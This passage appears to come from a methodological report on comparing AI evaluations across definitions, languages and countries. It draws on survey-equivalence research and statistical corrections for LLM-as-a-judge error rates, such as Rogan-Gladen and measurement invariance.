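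BBQ, a popular benchmark for bias, may also have the wrong label. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there's no way to know. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also just be bad at reasoning. In the study, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. Developers of recent commercial models often report this score as their only measure of bias. A new model could therefore appear less biased than the last one because it reasons better.

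Sometimes the labels did distinguish different quantities. Refusal benchmarks reward a model for refusing harmful requests, while "over-refusal" benchmarks penalize it for refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, as the over-refusal benchmarks' creators expected. Both kinds are about safety, so whether one model is "safer" than another can depend on which kind an evaluator has in mind.

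Similar problems come up when people measure texts instead of models. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares ratings by language models with older measures of the same concepts. For sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), the average rating by seven language models had a correlation of only 0.29 with an older measure based on a dictionary of words, so the two capture rather different things. A researcher who looked only at the language models might miss this difference and conclude that sentiment is easy to measure, because the models agreed with one another more on sentiment than on any other concept.

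### How precise does a definition have to be?

A shared definition is precise enough for a particular comparison if the cases it leaves open could not change the conclusion. Evaluators therefore don't need to define everything as precisely as possible, and trying to do so can make a definition too narrow.

Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 responses. The evaluators agree on a definition of stereotyping that doesn't say whether true generalizations count:

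| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Clear stereotypes | 40 | 30 |
| True generalizations | 5 | 25 |
| Total if true generalizations count | 45 | 55 |

The definition is too vague to rank these two systems, because the first is worse if only the clear stereotypes count and the second is worse if the true generalizations count too. If the first system had 80 clear stereotypes, it would be worse either way, and the evaluators could leave open whether true generalizations count. They would still need to decide that before stating how many times more often one system stereotypes than the other.

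Bean and colleagues advise evaluators to at least say what they exclude from a concept when experts disagree about it, for example that repeating a memorized answer is not reasoning. If a concept has several parts, as it did in 61.2% of the articles they reviewed, they recommend measuring each part separately. In the table, this would mean reporting the clear stereotypes and the true generalizations as two figures, which readers could combine as they saw fit.

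Evaluators often skip writing a good definition, partly because it takes a lot of work. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could help define two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and "digital empathy" (empathy in conversations between people and AI systems). Each definition consisted of patterns with blanks to fill in. One pattern for hate-based rhetoric was text that mentions a target group and conveys a hateful expression toward it. The definition then listed the groups and the kinds of expression that count, such as slurs or comparisons with animals.

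The researchers compared three ways of writing these definitions. In the first, OpenAI's o3 model wrote one directly from a set of instructions. In the second, o3 played several roles, researching the literature, simulating a discussion among experts, and then drafting a definition and checking it repeatedly. In the third, the researchers put a definition from a published paper into the same format by hand. One expert on each concept spent about 15 hours scoring the results from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). *Usability* here means how well the definition connects the concept to things people can observe, and *detail* means how fine its distinctions are.

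| | Direct | Several roles | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric: clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: usability | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: detail | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Digital empathy: clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: usability | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: detail | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The more elaborate method didn't produce clearly better definitions than the direct one, and its definition of empathy was much less clear. Its main advantage was that it recorded where each part of the definition came from. The definitions from published papers scored worst overall, but they weren't written for this format, so Agarwal and colleagues warn against treating the low scores as a sign of inferiority. The scores are also too limited to show which method is best, because the study used only one expert per concept, and both experts were co-authors.

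The experts' comments are more useful than the scores because they show how a long, detailed definition can still be vague. One AI-written definition specified the characteristics that make a set of people a target group, but its list of groups left out some of these characteristics and added migration status. Two teams would count different texts if one used the characteristics and the other used the list. Another definition listed non-binary people under both "gender" and "gender identity". A list of supposedly inferior traits included low intelligence and moral corruption but did not cover claims that a group is ugly.

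Some definitions were precise but too narrow. One identified emotional support by searching for "here for you", "listen" or "understand". A program could apply this rule unambiguously, but it would count "I understand that your payment is late" and miss "That sounds awful". Every team using the rule would get the same number, but it would be a poor measure of empathy.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested how much the three definitions of each concept had in common by labeling the same texts under each definition and trying to predict one set of labels from another. A score of 1 means that one set completely determines the other, and 0 means that it doesn't help predict the other at all. The scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.12 to 0.32 for digital empathy. Even at the highest score, one set of labels left about half of the uncertainty about the other.

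Despite these low scores, the definitions might rank AI systems the same way. Two definitions could divide hateful text into different categories but agree on which texts are hateful. Errors in the labels would also lower the scores. The study didn't test whether people label texts more accurately with the AI-written definitions, or whether evaluators find them helpful in practice. It presents them as drafts for people to improve, and says the usual alternative is to have no explicit definition.

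### Agreeing on the words

Two teams may adopt the same definition word for word and still understand it differently. Chouldechova and colleagues judged the ten political requests against OpenAI's usage policy, which at the time told people not to "perform or facilitate" certain harmful activities, including political lobbying. One request asked for help in building an AI system for lobbying. A language model responded with an outline of the steps, which would have been of little use to anyone without experience of political campaigns. Whether this response violated the policy depends on what "facilitate" means, so two laboratories could both follow the policy and still disagree about the response. Chouldechova and colleagues called the case borderline.

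This is a serious objection because when two procedures share a definition but give different results, evaluators normally take that as a sign that at least one is faulty. If the teams use the same words but mean different things by them, both procedures may be working as intended.

Evaluators can look for hidden disagreement about a definition by having both teams label the same responses before they compare any systems. Suppose the teams label 200 responses and disagree about 20. If the 20 have nothing in common, the cause is probably carelessness. If 15 of them are general outlines like the one about lobbying, the teams probably understand "facilitate" differently. The teams can then add a rule about outlines to the definition. This changes the estimand for at least one team, which must rescore its earlier responses before comparing them with new ones.

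The teams may still disagree about cases that didn't come up among the 200. A new system might produce a kind of response that nobody thought of when writing the definition, and agreement is harder when people in different countries have to share one definition. The teams can still make some comparisons by counting the disputed responses both ways, as in the stereotyping example, and checking whether their conclusion stays the same.

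Sometimes the teams will understand each other and still disagree about what should count, for example about whether a true generalization about a group can be a stereotype. Adding detail to the definition won't resolve this, and a vaguer wording that both can accept would only hide the disagreement. They would do better to write two definitions, give them different names, and score every system on both.

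## How can tests in different languages and countries be compared?

Political scientists had to compare answers across countries long before anyone tested a language model. By the 1960s they were surveying several countries at once. If they asked everyone the same questions, some questions made little sense in some places. But if they wrote new questions for each country, they couldn't tell whether the answers differed because of the people or because of the questions.

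Johnson's *Approaches to Equivalence in Cross-Cultural and Cross-National Survey Research* (1998) reviews 35 years of work on this problem and finds more than 50 terms for kinds of "equivalence". Johnson sorts most of them into two groups. Interpretive equivalence means a concept has the same meaning in each culture. Procedural equivalence concerns the measures and methods, and its strictest forms require identically worded questions. Johnson says most researchers would call interpretive equivalence an absolute requirement, while procedural equivalence is sometimes unnecessary or even undesirable. He thinks many researchers still prefer identical wording, even when they have evidence that people understand it differently, because it makes the data easier to analyze.

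Identical wording is also hard to achieve. The usual check is back-translation, in which one bilingual person translates the questionnaire, a second translates it back without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the result with the original. Suppose an English question asks how many friends someone has, and the first translator picks a word that covers anyone the person greets by name. The second translator may still translate that word as "friends", so the two English versions match even though the translated question is about a broader group of people.

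Even with a perfect translation, the same procedure can affect groups differently. Johnson cites evidence that African American respondents were less likely to report drug use by telephone than in person, while White respondents showed no such difference. A survey that telephoned everyone would then understate drug use more among African American respondents than among White respondents.

### A shared core and local questions

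In *Equivalence in Cross-National Research* (1966), Adam Przeworski and Henry Teune proposed that researchers ask some questions in every country and others only where they fit, then build one scale from both. Researchers keep a local question if, within its own country, people's answers to it correlate with their answers to the shared questions.

In an invented example, researchers want to compare political activity in countries A and B. They define it as anything people do to influence who governs or what the government does. They start with three yes-or-no questions that should make sense in both countries: whether someone has contacted an official, attended a public meeting about a political issue, or tried to persuade others how to vote. In each country, they check that people who say yes to one question tend to say yes to the others. Each person's core score is their number of yeses.

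The researchers then try out four more questions and calculate how strongly each one correlates with the core score:

| Question | Correlation in A | Correlation in B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave money to a campaign | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Put up a campaign sign | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Belongs to a political party | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Belongs to a neighborhood association | 0.05 | 0.40 |

They keep the first two questions in A and the last two in B, so everyone gets a score from 0 to 5. A woman in B who belongs to a party and a neighborhood association and has attended one public meeting gets 3 on this combined scale. If she were given the core and A's local questions instead, she would get 1 and look almost inactive.

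The procedure is less good at comparing how active the two countries are. Suppose the average core score is 1.2 in both, while people say yes to 0.9 local questions on average in A and 0.5 in B. The totals are 2.1 and 1.7, and the whole difference comes from questions that the two countries don't share. People in A may be more active, or it may be easier to put up a sign than to join a party. The correlations can't settle this, because they show whether people who are active in one way tend to be active in another, but not how much effort each activity takes.

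The core can also lead researchers to reject good questions. In a country where officials listen only to the well connected, people without connections may protest instead. Protesting fits the definition, but researchers would drop it if it were uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with contacting officials. The same problem came up with the Apgar score for newborns, whose five signs need not correlate. Researchers who use the procedure therefore need a reason to expect the parts of their concept to correlate.

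The later paper *A note on measuring political participation in comparative research* applies the approach to a large set of indicators of participation and finds it preferable to using identical indicators everywhere. It also finds the common distinction between "conventional" and "unconventional" participation unnecessary. Johnson calls a study of social structure and personality in Poland and the United States an excellent example of the approach, but he says researchers seem unable to use the approach when they pool the data from all countries into a single analysis.

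### Finding a core that works

Przeworski and Teune later distinguished *common* indicators, which researchers can use in every country and which vary within each, from *identical* ones, which also indicate the same property everywhere. In the example above, party membership is a common indicator but not an identical one. People in both A and B can answer the question, but membership indicates political activity only in B.

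Janda (1971), in *Conceptual Equivalence and Multiple Indicators in the Cross-National Analysis of Political Parties*, used data on 90 parties to look for identical indicators. One of his concepts was institutionalization, roughly how far a party has become a lasting organization independent of its current leaders. He started with six indicators, including the party's year of origin, how many times it had changed its name, and the stability of its vote. He then used factor analysis, a statistical method for identifying a single underlying quantity that could explain why indicators rise and fall together.

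One such quantity explained 45% of the variation in the six indicators. Name changes correlated with it at only 0.22, so Janda dropped that indicator, and the share explained rose to 54%. Removing a second indicator would have raised it to 63%, but the shorter scale would have been slightly less reliable (0.78 instead of 0.80).

Janda next divided the parties by region. On the five remaining indicators, parties in Europe and the English-speaking countries averaged 0.61, and those in Africa south of the Sahara averaged −0.56, where 0 is roughly the average for all 90 parties. This gap is large, but one of the indicators is the year of origin, and many African states had only just become independent, so even a well-organized party there couldn't be old. If institutionalization includes having lasted a long time, the gap is real. If it means being able to outlast the current leaders, the year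 of origin puts parties in new states at a disadvantage.

Country-specific indicators might have helped, but Janda didn't look for any because, he said, he was ignorant of other cultures. Przeworski and Teune's procedure requires people who know each country well enough to propose good local questions. Researchers who lack that knowledge tend to use questions they can ask in every country, and they can use a statistical check only to choose among indicators that somebody has already proposed.

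### Between one measure for all and no comparison

Adcock and Collier describe two tendencies in political research. Some scholars pay little attention to context and use one measure everywhere, while others doubt that any measure can work outside the place it came from. Adcock and Collier look for a middle ground and describe three ways for researchers to keep one systematized concept while letting context affect how they observe it.

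One way to compare countries is to look for the same thing in different places. Researchers who study political opposition usually look at parties and legislatures, but in some countries much of the opposition comes from interest groups. Historians of social policy used to call the United States a "welfare laggard" because it had no large European-style programs before the 1930s. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that they had looked at the wrong policies, since the country already had distinctive programs such as veterans' benefits and support for mothers and children.

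AI evaluators may need to do the same when they look for gender bias. In French, a model that writes about a nurse or an engineer often has to choose a masculine or feminine form, so evaluators can count those choices. In English, these nouns are the same for men and women, so evaluators would learn more from the names and pronouns the model uses. Both methods would measure the same tendency to assume someone's gender from their job.

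Another way is to use different indicators in different countries. In a five-country study of political participation, Nie, Powell and Prewitt used four fairly standard indicators everywhere. The fifth, party membership, meant roughly the same thing in four of the countries but something different in the United States, so there they used taking part in election campaigns instead. The Canadian example also uses different indicators, with separate lists of toxic expressions for English and French.

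Researchers can also use different indicators for different periods. By the late twentieth century, a country had to let all adults vote to count as a full democracy. Applying that standard to the nineteenth century would exclude the classic early cases of democratization in Europe. Some scholars therefore ask whether a country was fully democratic by the norms of its time. This makes the two periods comparable only in how well countries met those norms. A country from 1880 and one from 1990 could both count as fully democratic, although women could vote only in the second. Readers would be wrong to conclude that the same share of adults could vote in both.

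The last way is to use the same indicator in every country and adjust its values. Moene and Wallerstein wanted to measure public spending on people outside the labor force. They argued that public health spending in the United States goes largely to people outside the labor force, while in the other countries it covers workers too. To make the figures roughly equivalent, they multiplied health spending in the other countries by a number below 1. For example, if a country spends 6% of its national income on public health care and half of that goes to people outside the labor force, the adjusted figure is 3%.

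Evaluators may also have to adjust the limit on how much a model can write. They usually set this limit in tokens, and the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. Suppose a text takes three times as many tokens in Telugu as in English. A limit of 300 tokens would then allow only a third as much text in Telugu, and might cut off a response before harmful details near the end appear. Evaluators could raise the Telugu limit to 900 tokens, which would let the model write as much as it can in English, even though the two procedures would then use different limits.

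Adapting a measure isn't always an improvement. Many scholars who study recent democratization deliberately use a minimal definition of democracy, based on formal procedures such as elections, and apply it the same way everywhere. They know that these procedures can mean different things in different places, but they think the procedures matter in themselves. Adcock and Collier accept this as a reasonable choice for some purposes. They also insist that anyone who adapts a measure must defend the change with evidence. Otherwise, evaluators could explain away any awkward result by saying that the country is different.

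### How far can a definition stretch?

If a definition doesn't fit a new country, researchers can broaden it. Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, warned that political scientists were doing this too readily as they expanded their studies from the West to the whole world. He called this conceptual stretching, and argued that it let them cover more countries only by saying less about each one, and often less precisely.

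Sartori returned to the problem in a later article, *Comparing and Miscomparing* (1991), with a story about a student who studies the "cat-dog". The student hypothesizes that all cat-dogs bark, but after three years of research he finds that many don't. He spends another three years testing whether they all meow, and many don't do that either. Finally an oracle tells him that there is no such animal. Sartori's real example is the "one-party" state, a label scholars had used for the Soviet Union, Mexico, and countries such as Japan where one party kept winning free elections. He thought no theory about the causes of one-party rule could survive a test on such a mixture.

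"Harmful response" could easily become a label of this kind. If it covers instructions for making weapons, rude jokes and outdated medical advice, a model's rate of harmful responses may go up in one country and down in another for unrelated reasons. Two services could both score 3%, one because it insults people and the other because it gives poor advice about medicines. Both figures would be accurate, but a regulator could learn very little from them about how the services compare.

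One test of a broad definition is whether it still excludes anything. Janda illustrates this with the word "group", which Sartori had criticized because social scientists applied it to everything and never found a non-group. A definition that passes this test can still be too narrow. One scholar defined a political party as a membership association whose stated purpose is to nominate candidates for elected office, which ruled out many African organizations that called themselves parties. Another went to the opposite extreme and counted any political organization that regarded itself as a party and that others generally regarded as one. This definition included the African parties but did not specify what they had in common with parties elsewhere.

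A shared definition of toxicity can have the same fault. Suppose evaluators define toxic text as whatever fluent speakers in each country call toxic. This definition excludes plenty of text, and evaluators can apply it anywhere. But speakers in one country may count only insults as toxic, while speakers in another also count swearing among friends. The rates would show how often each service produces text that local people would call toxic, which may be what a company wants to know, but they wouldn't show which service insults its users more.

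Researchers can also go wrong by being too strict. *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited* (Collier and Mahon, 1993) describes six imaginary cases and six attributes, where each case has five of the attributes and lacks a different one. A researcher defines the concept by the first case's five attributes, then removes the attribute that each later case lacks. After the sixth case no attributes are left, and the researcher may give up on the concept, even though any two of the cases share four attributes.

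Collier and Mahon recommend looking at all the cases together before dropping anything. They compare such concepts to a family whose members resemble one another without all sharing a single feature. A definition could, for example, require any five of the six attributes. They add that researchers must explain why the attributes belong together, because otherwise almost any list could pass as a family.

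Demeaning text is probably a concept of this sort. One way to demean a man is to treat him as a child. An English speaker can do this by calling him "boy", and a French speaker can do it by addressing a stranger with the familiar *tu* instead of the formal *vous*. Defining demeaning text as text that denies somebody the respect due to an adult covers both examples and still excludes ordinary criticism, whereas a definition limited to patterns found in every language would miss both. Annotators can then use a separate list of patterns for each language, as long as every pattern fits the shared definition.

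A shared definition can be as broad as needed to fit each country, provided it still supports the comparison people want to make. Sartori advised asking in which respect two things are comparable. Apples and pears are comparable as fruit but not in shape. Similarly, two chatbots may be comparable in how often they deny people respect but not in how often they use the wrong pronoun.

### Translated exams and local exams

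Developers often test a model in many languages by translating an English benchmark. A common choice is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. *Global MMLU* (Singh et al., 2024) found that 28% of these questions depend on culturally sensitive knowledge. Among the questions that need geographic knowledge, 84.9% are about North America or Europe. The paper introduced a version in 42 languages that labels questions as culturally sensitive or culturally neutral, and models ranked differently on the two sets.

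Translation keeps the content of the questions the same, but whether that makes the scores comparable depends on the estimand. A model that correctly answers a Swahili question about American law shows that it can use its knowledge of American law in Swahili. Translated questions therefore suit evaluators who want to know how much of its English knowledge a model keeps when the language changes. Evaluators who want to know how useful the model is to people in Kenya need questions about Kenyan law, which even a perfect translation of MMLU would not include.

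Romanou and colleagues (2024) took the local approach in *INCLUDE*, which draws on almost 200,000 questions from local exams and covers 44 languages. These questions are closer to what people in each place need to know, but the scores are harder to compare between languages. The questions in one language might come mostly from school exams and those in another from exams for doctors. A score of 70% in the first language and 50% in the second wouldn't show that the model is worse in the second.

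Evaluators could combine the two approaches as Przeworski and Teune did. The culturally neutral questions would form the core, and evaluators would add questions from each language's own exams. They would then check within each language whether models that do well on the core also do well on the local questions. A weak correlation wouldn't necessarily mean the local questions are flawed. Knowledge of Korean history may have little to do with skill in chemistry, for example, and in that case evaluators would do better to report two scores.

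### Safety in ten languages

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose earlier name was the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also runs joint tests across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes one exercise, led by Singapore, in which participants tested the same two models in ten languages, including English, French, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. All participants used the same five categories of harm, including privacy and violent crime. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, and both a language model and human annotators judged the responses.

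The models' safeguards varied by language and by type of harm. But the automated judge's reliability also varied, so its scores alone can't show where a model is safest. For example, a judge that misses more harmful responses in Telugu than in French can make a model look safer in Telugu than it is. Human labels in each language can reveal this error, as long as the annotators agree on which responses are harmful. The participants concluded that such tests need clearer guidelines for annotators and translations that take account of local culture.

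The industry group MLCommons grades AI systems with its safety benchmark AILuminate, which has English and French versions. A system's grade depends partly on how its rate of unsafe responses compares with that of a reference system. Such grades can make two languages easier to compare, because a harder set of prompts should also raise the reference system's rate. But equal grades need not mean equal rates of unsafe responses. Suppose the reference system responds unsafely 2% of the time in English and 4% in French, and each version of the benchmark uses the rate for its own language. A system that matches the reference in both languages would get the same grade in each, although it would respond unsafely twice as often in French.

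### When local questions are harder

Adapting a test to another language, even just by translating it, can unintentionally make it easier or harder. For example, a biology question might ask what a carnivore eats. An English speaker has to know the answer, but the everyday German word for a carnivore is *Fleischfresser*, literally "meat-eater", so the German question contains its own answer. The translation is still correct, and translating it back into English would confirm that.

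Differences in difficulty do less damage when evaluators compare systems within one language. Suppose two models take an English test and a separately written Swahili test:

| | English test | Swahili test |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 80% | 60% |
| Second model | 70% | 50% |

The first model scores higher on both tests, and the difficulty of the Swahili questions can't explain its lead, because both models answered the same ones. The scores don't show that either model is worse in Swahili than in English, since the Swahili test may be harder. The models are 10 points apart on both tests, but the gap in ability may be larger in one language than in the other. Many people choosing a model for a Swahili service need only the comparison within Swahili.

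To claim that a model is worse in Swahili than in another language, evaluators need some way to link the tests in the two languages. They can use a core of shared questions, provided that translation hasn't changed how hard those questions are. They can also ask bilingual people to answer both versions, but Johnson warns that these people may not be typical of those who speak only one language, and may not answer in the same way in both. Survey researchers have statistical tests for detecting questions that behave differently from one country to another. These tests are needed because, according to *Apples and Oranges*, the assumption that people in different countries respond to questions in equivalent ways is "frequently violated", with serious consequences for comparisons.

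### Whose definition?

A definition from one country can fit another poorly, however carefully researchers adapt the questions. Anthropologists and psychologists call a concept *etic* if people understand it the same way across cultures, and *emic* if it has meaning only in one or a few. When researchers treat a concept from their own culture as if it were universal, they are using what the psychologist John Berry called an "imposed etic". Identical questions make this hard to notice, because people will usually answer a question even if the concept behind it means little to them.

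One remedy is "decentering", which Werner and Campbell proposed. Researchers revise all versions of a questionnaire, including the original, until their meanings are close. In ordinary back-translation, the original stays fixed and every other version has to match it. Evaluators could revise definitions the same way. If French speakers say that a definition of demeaning text ignores forms of address, the English-speaking team can add a more general clause about denying respect, then check its own responses for cases it had missed. The team would also have to rescore its old results, as after any change of definition.

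For this to work, people from each country need to take part early. Johnson distinguishes consulting local experts from making them full partners in the research, and says the partnership should continue through every stage. A consultant who sees only the finished definition can correct its examples but will find it hard to say that the whole concept is wrong. But partnership is slower and more expensive, which may be why so many teams translate an existing test instead.

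Some differences will remain because people disagree about what is wrong or because their laws differ. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany but not in the United States. Evaluators could define an illegal response in both countries as one that breaks the law where the user lives. Like "democratic by the norms of its time", this definition compares each case with a local standard. A model that produced the same text everywhere could then have a higher rate of illegal responses in Germany, and that rate would be correct. It would be useful to a company that wants to obey the law in both countries, but it would not be evidence that the model behaves worse in German.

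## What statistics can put different tests on one scale?

Two teams that share a definition of "demeaning" may still get different results just because their judges make different mistakes or one test is harder than the other. Statisticians have methods for removing such differences, some from medical screening and others from educational testing. These methods can't settle a disagreement about what should count as demeaning, and they all rest on assumptions that evaluators can check only in part.

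### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

The share of responses that a judge flags depends on the true rate and on the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR). Evaluators who know the TPR and FPR can work backward from the flagged share $A$ to an estimate of the true rate:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{A - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models used as judges.

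Suppose the Canadian evaluators use one judge for English and another for French, and both judges apply the same definition of toxic speech:

| | English service | French service |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's TPR | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Share of responses flagged | 13.5% | 17% |
| Corrected rate | 0.085 / 0.85 = 10% | 0.07 / 0.70 = 10% |

The French service looks about a quarter more toxic than the English one only because the two judges err differently. The correction still works as long as the evaluators know how each judge errs. If they had measured only the English judge's error rates and used them for both languages, they would have estimated the French service's toxicity rate at 14%.

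To learn the TPR and FPR, people have to label some responses in each language. The labeled sample is limited, so the two rates are themselves uncertain, and this adds to the uncertainty of the result. If the judge assesses $n$ responses and people have labeled $m_1$ toxic and $m_0$ harmless ones, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{A(1-A)}{n} + (1-\hat{\alpha})^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat{\alpha}^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

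The first term in the numerator comes from the limited number of responses, and the other two come from the limited number of labels. Suppose each judge assesses 10,000 responses, and people label 200 toxic and 200 harmless ones in each language. Before the correction, the gap between the services is 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 1 point. After the correction, the gap is zero, with a margin of 6.4 points. The first margin is smaller because it ignores the judges' mistakes. Having the judges assess a million responses per service would only reduce the corrected margin to 6.3 points.

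Labels for harmless responses matter more here, because 90% of the responses are harmless and a small error in the estimated FPR affects all of them. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten responses of each kind first, then using the results to divide the remaining labels. In the Canadian case, a plain random sample of 400 responses per language would contain about 360 harmless responses and 40 toxic ones, which is close to the best division and would cut the margin to 5.3 points.

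The correction works badly with a poor judge because it divides by $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, which is then small. If a judge flags 55% of toxic responses and 45% of harmless ones, an error of 1 point in the flagged share becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate. The formula can also give impossible answers. If the French judge had flagged only 8% of responses, the corrected rate would have been about −3%. The true rate might then be close to zero, or the FPR estimate might be too high.

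### Why not just use the people's labels?

If people label a random sample of 400 responses anyway, the evaluators could ignore the judge and report the share that the people found toxic. In the Canadian example this would be better than the correction, because the margin of error on the gap between the two services would be 4.2 points instead of 5.3.

Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise result than the same number of human labels. They tested seven language models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where users say which of two replies they prefer. None was accurate enough to meet this condition, though the stronger ones came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. So whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the task as well as the judge.

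Another method, prediction-powered inference, combines people's labels with the judge's. It starts from the share of toxic responses that people found in the labeled sample, then adjusts it using the difference between the shares the judge flags in all the responses and in the sample. Suppose people find 9% of the French sample toxic, while the judge flags 16% of the sample and 17% of all the French responses. The sample is probably a little less toxic than the rest, so the estimate should go up, but by less than the full percentage point because the judge is unreliable. With the judge described above, the best weight for the difference is a little under one half, which gives an estimate of about 9.4%.

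This method would cut the margin on the gap between the services to about 3.2 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally when methods of this kind are more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. These methods don't require a model of how the judge errs. On this basis, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) distinguishes work on the judge's TPR and FPR, its own subject, from methods that treat the judge's decisions only as a helpful signal.

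Prediction-powered inference needs a labeled sample that resembles the responses being measured. Evaluators often break this condition on purpose by adding extra toxic responses to study how the judge handles them. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference then gives a biased answer, while the Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in the sample as in the rest of the responses. A team that labeled 200 toxic and 200 harmless French responses could therefore use the Rogan-Gladen correction but not prediction-powered inference, which is more precise.

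Both methods assume that the human annotators' labels are correct. If the English and French annotators understand the definition differently, the calculation will adjust each judge's rate to fit its own annotators' labels, and the two corrected rates will measure different quantities.

### One correction for two systems

It is tempting to measure a judge's TPR and FPR once and reuse them for every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. When evaluators apply the same correction to two systems, the FPR drops out of the difference:

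$$\hat{\alpha}_1 - \hat{\alpha}_2 = \frac{A_1 - A_2}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

A shared correction can therefore only widen the gap between two scores. If the judge's mistakes have put the systems in the wrong order, the correction makes that error larger.

Fiedler tested this with two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of its lead:

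| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled the error, and nothing in its output indicated a problem. The separate corrections avoided a confident mistake but were too imprecise to use, because the judge barely distinguished Gemma 3's correct answers from its wrong ones (the judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by only 0.09). Prediction-powered inference identified the correct winner but overstated the lead, and its interval did not contain the true value.

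Fiedler recommends reporting $\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ for each system, along with the difference between systems. In biology, these figures clearly indicated a problem. In mathematics they looked acceptable, but the shared correction put Qwen 2.5 ahead with high confidence when the two models were practically tied. Evaluators can therefore use these figures to rule out a shared correction, but not to prove that one is safe.

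### Measurement invariance

A judge's TPR and FPR make sense when each response either meets the definition or doesn't. Psychologists and survey researchers usually measure things that come in degrees, such as trust or ability, and they can't look up anyone's true level. They ask instead whether people with the same level would get the same scores whichever group they belong to. Meredith defined this property, measurement invariance, in 1993. If $X$ is the score, $\xi$ is the amount of the concept and $g$ is the group, then

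$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores. Once we know how much of the concept someone has, learning their group should tell us nothing more about their likely score. Two groups can still have very different averages, provided that the difference comes from the concept.

To test for invariance, researchers usually assume that each answer depends on the concept in a straight line:

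$$x = \tau + \lambda\xi + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\tau$ is the starting point, $\lambda$ is how much the answer rises with the concept, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation. Suppose surveys in three countries ask people how much they trust the courts, and the lines are as follows:

| | $\tau$ | $\lambda$ | Average answer when trust is 2 | Average answer when trust is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
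| Country B | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Country C | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

People in B answer one point higher than equally trusting people in A, perhaps because the translated question sounds milder. The average answers in A and B are not comparable. But extra trust raises answers by the same amount in both, so researchers can still compare how strongly trust is related to something else, such as voting. Even that comparison would be misleading in C, because the same extra trust raises answers only half as much there.

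*Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, gives the usual names for the levels of invariance and what each allows:

- *Configural* invariance means that the same questions go together in every group. It doesn't by itself permit numerical comparisons.
- *Metric* invariance means that the $\lambda$s are equal as well, so researchers can compare relationships between concepts.
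- *Scalar* invariance means that the $\tau$s are also equal, so researchers can compare averages.

Meredith's definition is stricter than all of these because it also requires the random variation to be the same. Researchers fit a model in which the $\lambda$s or $\tau$s can differ between groups, then a model in which they can't, and check how much worse the second fits. The nudge study accepted a level if three standard measures of fit changed by no more than 0.01.

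The same test of invariance can compare language models with people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) suggests estimating these quantities from a sample of answers by each group. If the estimates differ significantly, the two sets of scores are not comparable. The paper finds that invariance fails for a personality test, which puts the earlier worry about giving such questionnaires to language models in statistical terms.

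### Finding the questions that changed

When invariance fails, evaluators will want to know which questions are responsible. A question has differential item functioning (DIF) if it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. A question about what carnivores eat probably has DIF when it is translated into German, because the everyday German word for a carnivore reveals the answer.

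A common way to look for DIF uses item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest version, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between $\theta$ and $b$, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Researchers who analyze the English and German results separately therefore get two scales that may not line up. To align the scales, they choose *anchor items*, questions they believe are equally hard in both languages.

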